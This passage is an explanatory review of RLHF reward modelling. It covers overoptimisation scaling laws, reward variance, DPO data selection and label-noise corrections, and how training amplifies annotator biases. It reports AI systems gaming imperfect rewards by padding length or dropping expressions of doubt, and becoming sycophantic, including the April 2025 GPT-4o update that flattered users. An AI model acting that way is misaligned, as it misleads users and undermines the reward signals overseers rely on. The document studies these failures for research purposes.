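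For reinforcement learning, the best formula was $d\,(a - b \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the original for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of reward-model error. Random error in the scores makes the true gain smaller than the apparent gain. If quality and error both follow normal distributions and are independent, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals

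$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. This kind of error lowers $a$ but cannot make the answers worse, because some share of the gain is always real. The researchers attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may have been trained only on cases where longer answers were better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This fits the earlier distinction between random label errors, which preserve the order of answers, and errors that depend on the content, which can reverse it.

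More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold reward unchanged, while training on four times as many new ones improved it substantially. For a team with a weak reward model, collecting more labels is therefore a better first step than running more passes over the existing ones.

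A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the answers at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The labels contained no errors, so the experiment measures overoptimisation from limited data and imperfect learning. Human error would add to that overoptimisation.

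### How far does more data move the peak?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of answer quality and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their theoretical model, the gain over the original policy is at most

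$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't become much better. The second applies because $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, and the best of a set of random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, so a team with more comparisons can benefit from optimising harder.

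A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then used each reward model to choose among $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any $n$.

That peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to $M$. But a plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the test could not separate the two. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data adds a similar amount. Under the square-root formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes 50 times as many new comparisons (computed here).

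The formula also fitted when random noise changed 33.6% of the gold model's labels. The curve therefore keeps its shape under such noise, but this result does not show how much lower the curve is. The good fit from 600 comparisons upward suggests that the threshold of 2,000 in the 2022 study was specific to its older models.

There are three reasons for caution:

- Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 along with the data. The gain may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of labels.
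- The researchers found each peak with the gold model. A team without one could easily stop too early or too late.
- The theory assumes that nothing can be learned about an answer that is missing from the dataset, but the test used new prompts and new answers. The fit therefore supports the formula better than it supports the explanation.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy. They cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model.

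### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

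Suppose a policy always writes acceptable condolence letters, and the reward model scores them all between 0.50 and 0.52. Even if the reward model ranks the letters perfectly, reinforcement learning will change the policy only slightly at each step, because it adjusts the policy in proportion to differences in score. If a policy chooses between two equally likely answers, cutting the variance of their scores by a factor of 1,000 makes the first training step about 32 times smaller (computed here). For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so the same cut raises this minimum time tenfold.

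They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly, by any factor, than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. This can happen because accuracy counts every pair equally, including pairs of answers the policy never produces. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers, the inaccurate model in the theorem ranks at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of the pairs correctly. A model would get this share by scoring one answer above all the others and misranking every other pair (computed here). If that answer is excellent and its score is well above the rest, the policy can learn it quickly.

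Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates gibberish from sensible text gives a weak policy plenty to learn from, but it gives nearly the same score to everything from a policy that no longer writes gibberish. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward with higher variance could even produce a better policy than training on the true reward.

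Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold without adding information, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. This rescaling also removes the effect of label noise that shrinks every margin equally. It does not remove the effect of noise concentrated in one topic, which flattens the scores there relative to the rest, so the policy learns most slowly on the topic with the worst labels.

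Some training methods, including the one in *Nemotron-Cascade*, divide each answer's score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. This enlarges small differences between scores, even when those differences are mostly error.

This result is a reason to collect comparisons between answers the current policy might plausibly give. Training a reward model on pairs of widely differing answers from many models can produce high benchmark accuracy without teaching it to distinguish between a single policy's answers. Before training the policy, a team can check for this problem by using the reward model to score several of the policy's own answers to each prompt and looking for prompts where the scores barely differ.

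### Why feedback goes stale

Feedback collected before training consists of judgements on the old policy's answers. As the policy changes, it produces answers that the labels cover less well, so the reward model becomes less reliable, and fewer of the distinctions it can still make are relevant to these answers. Collecting new judgements on the current policy's answers, known as on-policy data, avoids this problem.

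Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If a team divides a run into $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback before each, the final gold reward becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gold reward of a single round at the distance where the single round would peak (computed here). This prediction is probably optimistic. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. It also implies that the reward would rise without limit as $k$ grows, and the researchers say the formula must fail at some point. Refreshing the feedback would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random error.

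*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from programming, where tests can check the answers. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with reinforcement learning and kept the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test, as chosen responses, with programs that failed at least one, as rejected responses. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train new policies. The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks.

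| Reward used in training | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| The tests themselves | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The Skywork model is from the same series that did well on the general benchmarks described earlier, so good benchmark results did not make it effective for training policies here. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of on-policy data, because CodeScaler also learned from carefully verified problems, and its pipeline rejected invalid code and adjusted the scores. If a close match between the policy and the training answers were the main cause, the benefit should have been much larger for the 8-billion-parameter policy, since a policy of that size wrote the answers.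 But CodeScaler's lead over the other two reward models was only slightly larger with that policy (9.2 and 5.4 points) than with the 14-billion-parameter policy (8.3 and 5.2 points). The researchers also never refreshed the reward model as the new policies trained. Part of the benefit may instead come from the useful range of good and bad programs that a policy produces during training.

Feng and colleagues reported that their method of sampling around the current policy needed about 40% less training and labelling than other ways of sampling during training. This figure therefore doesn't measure the gain over a fixed dataset.

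### Which responses matter in DPO?

Researchers disagree about what makes comparisons useful for DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model gets, since a model is unlikely to write much better answers than the ones it learned to prefer. On this view, the rejected responses only have to differ enough from the chosen ones, and making them even worse adds little. A large quality gap between the two helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses.

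*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports results that seem to contradict this. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, relied on strong models for its preference data. The study took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and trained it with DPO on pairs from weak models instead, with chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected responses of lower quality. The average score was 0.4 points higher than with DPO on the original data. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen responses. It was worse than the Tülu model at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but training on its answers raised the Tülu model's accuracy by 5.5 points.

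A single formula can account for both views. Pukdee and colleagues showed that if chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $P_+$ and $P_-$, the Bradley-Terry reward is the logarithm of their ratio. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives the result DPO aims for with unlimited data (derived here):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P_+(y \mid x)}{P_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

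Suppose a model answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly before training, or odds of 4 to 1. The table shows its accuracy after DPO at $\beta = 1$ if correctness were the only difference between the answers. All figures are invented or computed here.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 95% correct | The model itself, 80% correct | 95% |
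| Small model, 60% correct | The model itself, 80% correct | 60% |
| Small model, 60% correct | Smaller model, 40% correct | 90% |
| Strong model, 95% correct | Smaller model, 40% correct | 99.1% |

When the rejected responses come from the model itself, training can only reproduce the quality of the chosen ones, whether that is better or worse than the model's own. When they come from a weaker model, the policy learns the difference between the two sources and applies it to its own, better answers, so it can become more accurate than either source. The last row also fits the claim about diminishing returns, because using rejected responses that are only 20% correct would raise the result only from 99.1% to 99.7%.

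The source of the rejected responses could therefore explain much of the conflict. The formula also suggests a risk in delta learning. If the small model's answers are both more accurate and longer than the smaller model's, the policy learns to write longer answers too. Real training departs from the formula in other ways, because the data are limited and most runs stop before they reach the optimum.

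The two views imply different filters. Filtered DPO, which Morimura and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a reward model to drop pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the policy currently generates. This protects against the loss in the second row of the table but would also discard the useful pairs in the third. A filter would have to evaluate both responses to distinguish these cases.

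In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found that every version of DPO they tried eventually made the policy worse when they trained it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains answers from 2022. They attribute this to training responses that were poorer than the policy's own.

Other methods select pairs by difficulty, dropping those where the model strongly contradicts the label, because these are often mislabelled or too hard to learn from. ROPO combines similar filtering with a loss designed for noisy labels. Cho and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO on several datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ROPO's win rate against DPO was 59% on UltraFeedback, 31% on HH-Golden (a version of the Anthropic data in which the chosen responses are better) and 26% on Nectar. On UltraFeedback, switching the base model to Llama or Mistral changed the win rate by only about one point.

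In these tests, the dataset mattered far more than the model family. All three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show how size affects the results. It also can't show whether the filter or the modified loss caused the failures. Selecting pairs with a large margin, the opposite of keeping hard pairs, has had similarly uneven results. Oh and colleagues found that their method, which chose pairs with a large implied gap, rarely beat random selection on win rate.

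### Correcting labels during DPO

A training method can change the label of a doubtful pair instead of dropping the pair. Label errors affect DPO's implied margins in the same way as they affect a reward model's, so a good correction would have to estimate each pair's chance of error separately.

PLC-DPO, the method proposed by Cho and colleagues, bases its estimate on the policy's own margin:

1. Compare the pair's margin with the recent average, and divide by the recent standard deviation to get a score $z$.
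2. Turn $z$ into three weights that add up to one. A high $z$ suggests that the label is right, a low $z$ that someone flipped it, and a $z$ near zero that the pair may be a tie.
3. Use the weights to mix three losses: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that is lowest when the margin is zero.
4. Blend the mixture with ordinary DPO, giving it more influence when one of the three weights dominates. For roughly the first 7% of training, use ordinary DPO alone.

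Researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows win rates on 80 questions against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. RE-PO also gives weight to the reversed label, and Dr.DPO adjusts how much each pair counts.

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
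| 0% | 66.9% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 53.1% |
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |

PLC-DPO had the highest win rate at every level of noise, but with 80 questions the standard error is more than five points (computed here). Repeating the training with three random seeds on clean data gave a standard deviation of 7.0 on the same questions. Variation of this size probably explains why PLC-DPO appears to do better with 20% of labels flipped than with none. The drops for RE-PO and Dr.DPO are probably too large to be due to chance.

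On two cleaner datasets, PLC-DPO was no better than ordinary DPO until the researchers added noise. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its average win rates against DPO trained on the same data were as follows.

| Labels flipped | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 69.5% |

The DPO opponent in this test also trained on the flipped labels, so the win rates rise partly because the flipped labels hurt DPO. ROPO did almost as well at 30% noise, with win rates of 69.3% and 68.7%.

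The method also reverses more labels than it should. In a test that flipped difficult pairs, the reversed label received 26.5% of the total weight when 5% of labels were flipped, and 47.0% when 30% were. Some of the excess may come from errors already in the dataset. But the score $z$ compares each margin with the average, so a pair can look flipped because the policy agrees with its label less strongly than usual.

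PLC-DPO's tie option contributed little. Removing it lowered the average win rate across four benchmarks from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed label lowered it to 51.6%. PLC-DPO still had a win rate of 68.5% against DPO when exact ties replaced 30% of the pairs. Giving a label and its reverse equal weight also pulls the margin towards zero, so the method can neutralise a tie without classifying it as one.

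A Skywork reward model judged most of these tests. Cho and colleagues also cite that model's agreement with their corrections as independent evidence that the corrections are right, but it isn't independent of the test results, because training on corrections that agree with the Skywork model will also tend to produce answers it scores highly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers from the 7-billion-parameter model instead, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 76.9% to 61.3% on the 80 questions. On AlpacaEval 2, where Claude judged only a sample of 200 answers, it fell from 61.4% to 56.8%, almost the same as ROPO's 56.5%.

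PLC-DPO relies on the policy's own margin, so it can't correct a mistake that the policy shares with the annotators. If both favour confident false answers, the margin will match the wrong label and the method will reinforce it. Starting the method too early is also risky. Without the initial period of ordinary DPO and the confidence check, its average win rate was 48.9%, slightly below DPO's.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, keep the label but reduce the influence of individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a response. They argue that a response with one false claim may contain many harmless words, so a wrong label shouldn't affect all of them equally. They derive an ideal weight for each token, which is lower when the label is more likely to be wrong and when the token's gradient is larger. Both quantities are hard to obtain, so their method instead pairs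 the tokens at the same position in the two responses and uses the difference between their probability ranks. They report improvements over methods that treat each response as a whole. But the tenth word of one response has no particular connection to the tenth word of another, so this difference may often be a poor guide to which words are at fault.

### Learning from thumbs-up data

KTO, the method for single answers mentioned earlier, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each answer with a general reference level instead of a rival answer. Let $s$ be the answer's implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $z_0$ be an estimate of the average implied reward of the policy's answers. The losses are

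$$L_{\text{up}} = \lambda_{\text{up}}\big(1 - \sigma(s - z_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \lambda_{\text{down}}\big(1 - \sigma(z_0 - s)\big)$$

A thumbs-up raises the answer's implied reward above the reference level, and a thumbs-down lowers it below that level. A team can adjust the weights $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{down}}$ to compensate for imbalanced feedback, for example when users click thumbs-up nine times as often as thumbs-down.

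KTO also responds less than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the policy. When a label contradicts the policy by a margin of 3, DPO's gradient is 0.95, close to its maximum. KTO's gradient at the same distance from the reference level is only 0.05, compared with 0.25 at the reference level itself (computed here, with $\lambda = 1$). This makes KTO less sensitive to careless clicks, but it also learns little from correct labels when the policy is confidently wrong.

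Another drawback of using single answers is that the effect of the prompt doesn't cancel out in thumbs-up data, as it does in DPO. So an ordinary answer to an easy question may get a thumbs-up while an excellent answer to a hard one gets a thumbs-down. KTO would then train the policy towards the ordinary answer and away from the excellent one.

Cho and colleagues compared DPO with a version of KTO that uses paired data. KTO's win rates against DPO, averaged over seven benchmarks (computed here), were 49% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 57% with the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 and 51% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. KTO can therefore match DPO when both have the same comparisons. Real thumbs-up data would be a harder test, because users choose which answers to rate and don't see a second answer to the same prompt.

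## Which flaws in human judgement does training amplify?

Training amplifies a flaw when most annotators share it. Random mistakes mainly shrink the reward model's margins, as shown earlier, but more labels only give the model stronger evidence for a shared bias. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points, so the preference is hard to tell from chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the preference is ten standard errors from chance.

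Quality control can amplify annotators' biases. If each annotator independently picks the longer answer 55% of the time, a majority of three picks it 57.5% of the time and a majority of five 59.3% (computed here). According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), people who label under the same conditions may also share a bias, and checks that look for disagreement would not remove it.

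### How a slight preference grows

Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are 100 words long and half are 200 words long, all equally good. If annotators prefer the longer ones 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry margin is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the highest-scoring answer however small the margin, so it returns a long answer whenever the sample contains one. This happens with probability $1 - (1/2)^n$, or 94% at $n=4$ and 99.6% at $n=8$. At $n=4$, the average length rises from 150 to 194 words. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives long answers 55% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ (all computed here).

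Selecting for score lengthens answers less when they also differ in quality. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average $1.77\rho$ standard deviations longer than the mean. For answers that average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50, that is 9 extra words at a correlation of 0.1 and 62 at a correlation of 0.7 (computed here). The increase depends on how much of the variation in scores follows length, which can be large even when people only weakly prefer longer answers.

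Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition for any unwanted feature. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that have the feature, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers with and without it. Under the optimal policy, that share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The change is close to zero if the reference model almost never or almost always shows the feature. Otherwise its direction depends on $m_1 - m_0$, and the exponential weights the highest-scoring answers most heavily. Suppose half of the answers are flattering and half are honest. Every honest answer scores 1, while 90% of the flattering answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Flattering answers therefore score lower on average. Training at $\beta = 2$ reduces their share from 50% to 45%, but training at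 $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 85% (computed here). A team that compared only average scores, or trained only at a high $\beta$, would miss the problem.

### Length

The best-documented case is the preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets using PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training on preferences. WebGPT has human labels, Stack has preferences inferred from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has pairs of answers written by a model, one meant to be better than the other. Twelve simulated annotators judged the results.

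| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Same, with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
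| Same, picking the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and PPO more than doubled the length of the answers. A reward model can favour length more consistently than people do because it averages out the large amount of randomness in individual labels. If it learned only length, its scores would correlate perfectly with length even if people chose the longer answer just 51% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this in training. The reward models' predictions were close to even for most pairs, and where they strongly favoured one answer, rightly or wrongly, it tended to be the longer one.

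Training a policy with length as the only reward worked about as well as using a learned reward model, which is a poor result for the reward models. But the simulated annotators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it became more descriptive instead.

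Newer reward models still have a length bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on a public Skywork dataset had a correlation of 0.53 between score and response length. The best correction method tested lowered it only to 0.47.

### Confident and polished answers

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge its accuracy from how it looks. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite a finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Their own analysis of ratings in PRISM, the international dataset described earlier, also suggests that people judge by appearance. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no association with the density of numbers and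 names in an answer. However, nobody checked the answers for accuracy, and the longer ones may have contained more facts.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated style by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then rewrote the result without that feature, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

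The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The models scored responses with list formatting higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists almost as often, so the two rankings rarely differed for this feature.

Reward models seem to acquire biases in two ways. In a sample of their training data, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. People still preferred lists in rewrites that changed nothing else, so the reward models had learned a taste that people have. People also chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, but they liked jargon less in the rewrites. Technical words may have accompanied more expert answers, and the reward models then rewarded the words themselves. The annotators may have judged correctly, and the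 flaw may have arisen in learning from their choices. In that case, better annotators would do little about the jargon problem.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in existing human preference data that people more often preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

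To see how often reward models share this preference, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made the model agree with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

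The second result supports the theory, since the researchers measured the score gaps on answers from a different model. The 30% to 40% is harder to interpret because a reward model that can't identify the right answer will sometimes score a false one higher whether or not the user suggested it. Such errors may account for part of the figure. Corrections also scored higher on most prompts, so a policy could become more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others during the same training run.

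Replacing people with AI judges may not reduce the preference for flattery. Shapira and colleagues see feedback from explicit rules or models as a way to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But in the rewriting experiment, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while the AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models were close to the human rate. The AI judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

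Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with it. Thumbs-up data from a chat product always fits this case, since users rate replies to their own messages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second account, *Expanding on what we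 missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and more tentative about causes.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had tested each change separately and found it beneficial. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

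Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.40 higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15. Any two changes leave the honest answer 0.10 ahead, but all three put it 0.05 behind, and strong optimisation can turn that small deficit into a large change in behaviour. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Several checks failed to stop the release:

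- Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test relied partly on the same kind of signal that it had just added to training. A bias in users' clicks would have raised the training reward and the test result together.
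- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their concern was more about tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI knows directly what it changed, what its tests showed and how it made the decision, but its account of the cause is less certain. It calls this account an "early assessment", believes that the changes weakened the main signal and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

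Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes add an early trial with volunteers. It planned to change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### What people say they want and what they reward

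Chen and colleagues tested how closely people's stated values match their behaviour, which matters because a team might hope to avoid these biases by asking people what they value. Their working paper uses data from 1,396 PRISM participants, who first scored how important they found qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, then rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt to estimate how much participants valued each feature of the text, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

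| Feature, per standard deviation | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The survey had not asked about length, the feature with the strongest association. People who said that a quality mattered more to them did not give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to measure it, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Their statements were therefore informative, but more about impressions of a model than about countable features of a text. The measures were also crude. For instance, "factual and informative" was measured by counting numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor test of whether anyone rewards accuracy.

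Specific requests were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length in other conversations. The estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight (computed here), though few people were that consistent.

Many participants in the study may also have had good reason to prefer longer answers, in which case their preference for length was not a flaw. The median answer had 57 words, and the researchers' search of the comments found that 24% of participants asked for more detail and only 7% asked for brevity. Those figures are rough, since the search missed most requests. The harm comes when reward overoptimisation keeps lengthening answers that are already long enough.

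### Balancing and rewriting the pairs

The most direct remedy for length bias is to remove pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues did this separately for each size of length difference. They also tried adding pairs in which even the rejected answer to a prompt is preferred to a good answer to a different prompt. Each table cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between its scores and answer length.

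| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points and left the WebGPT model barely better than guessing. Some of that drop is misleading, because the test labels also favour longer answers, and a reward model that ignores length can't use that to score higher. Balancing also discards data. On RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation between reward and length, so matching the numbers of long and short winners doesn't guarantee that a reward model stops using length.

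The trained policies gave equally mixed results. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than before training (148 tokens against 203) and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, but on RLCD it won only 44% of the time. Adding mismatched pairs kept the reward model accurate and gave win rates of 49%, 58% and 44% across the three datasets, but answers were still longer than before training.

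Counterfactual rewrites target features that merely accompany good answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Training on these pairs lowered the average rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without reducing accuracy on RewardBench. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

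The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's and their preference for flattery slightly weaker. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise a list even where a reader would want one. Including pairs in which the feature is appropriate and wins might prevent this, but someone would have to decide when it is appropriate. With 100 test pairs per feature, increases of four or five points could also be noise. Most of the work is generating and checking the rewrites, and the method can only correct biases that a team has already thought of.

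### Penalties in the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward requires no new labels. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length this way, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. On the third, answers were shorter than ordinary PPO's but won only 44% of comparisons against them.

A penalty can also work as intended but cause a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

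| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the decline. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping the doubts improved both parts of the reward. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Length may also be linked to agreement. Among 14,375 answers from eight models to people describing a conflict in which they were at fault, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not measurably change sycophancy.

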